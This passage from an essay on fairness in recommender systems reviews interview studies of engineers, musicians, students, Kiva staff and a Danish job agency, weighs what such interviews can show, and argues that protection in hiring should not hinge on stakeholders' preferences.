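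Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 engineers from seven very large technology companies in 2022. They asked about a recent project before mentioning fairness, to see how central it was to the work. Company lawyers told the engineers which sensitive data they could not use, but most of the engineers' goals went well beyond the law. One was trying to be fair to content creators of different regions, genders and religions, and to demote products that were cheap only because a government subsidised them. Another worried that popular items would become ever more popular. One said that treating thousands of groups equally was nearly impossible. In a typical project, the engineers devised more than five measures of their own.

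### How much the interviews can show

These studies are better evidence of which claims exist than of how common they are. Ferraro and colleagues' sample of nine musicians wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would miss a view held by one musician in ten 39 per cent of the time. Sonboli and colleagues recruited whichever students were willing. At the Danish agency, managers suggested which employees to interview, sales staff suggested which companies, and one of the two researchers works there.

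Another weakness of the Kiva studies is that they report only what employees said. At least one of these employees also funds loans, but an employee's claim that other lenders feel uneasy about choosing between two needy people is still an informed guess. Employees of a charity devoted to financial inclusion are also likely to think about fairness more than most companies' staff do.

People's stated views may also differ from their choices. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even when they knew about the bias. The students who supported fairness to providers didn't have to give up anything they wanted to watch or buy. Self-interest can also affect people's answers. Ferraro and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer if it favoured them, even when they were told plainly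 that it was very biased against another group.

More exposure can be unwelcome to the people it is meant to help. Yan and colleagues mention earlier research with content creators and dating-app users, which suggests that people can face harassment when they are shown to an audience outside the one they want.

### Why protection should not depend on preferences

One reply to all of this is that the law already specifies which attributes matter, at least in areas like hiring, and that a job seeker's protection shouldn't depend on what other people want. In the Danish interviews, employees of the agency described clients who did not want candidates close to retirement, or women who had small children or might soon go on maternity leave. These clients are stakeholders too, so a standard that gave some weight to everyone's wishes would give weight to theirs, even though anti-discrimination law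 exists because of preferences like these. Similarly, a Kiva employee said that the site would not need to intervene if lenders didn't consider some people worthier than others.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) includes governments among the parties with an interest in a job recommender and notes that their rules may be legally binding. From a government's point of view, it suggests checking whether qualified candidates from protected and unprotected groups are equally likely to be contacted. Many of the Danish participants arrived at nearly the same check. But like LinkedIn's rule, it depends on who counts as qualified.

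The reply is right about hiring but doesn't apply to most of the other cases. As Yan and colleagues note, US law forbids racial discrimination in recommending jobs but not in recommending dates. Kiva's concern with fairness comes from its mission, not from regulation. Even where sex is a protected attribute, Kiva still has to decide whether to compare women's chances in the world or on its site. The people affected by such choices have a reasonable claim to be asked about them.

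How much say they should have depends on what is at stake for others. Letting the students switch off a fairness rule seems harmless enough for one person's music recommendations. If a recruiter could switch it off, the decision would go back to the client who doesn't want to hire mothers.
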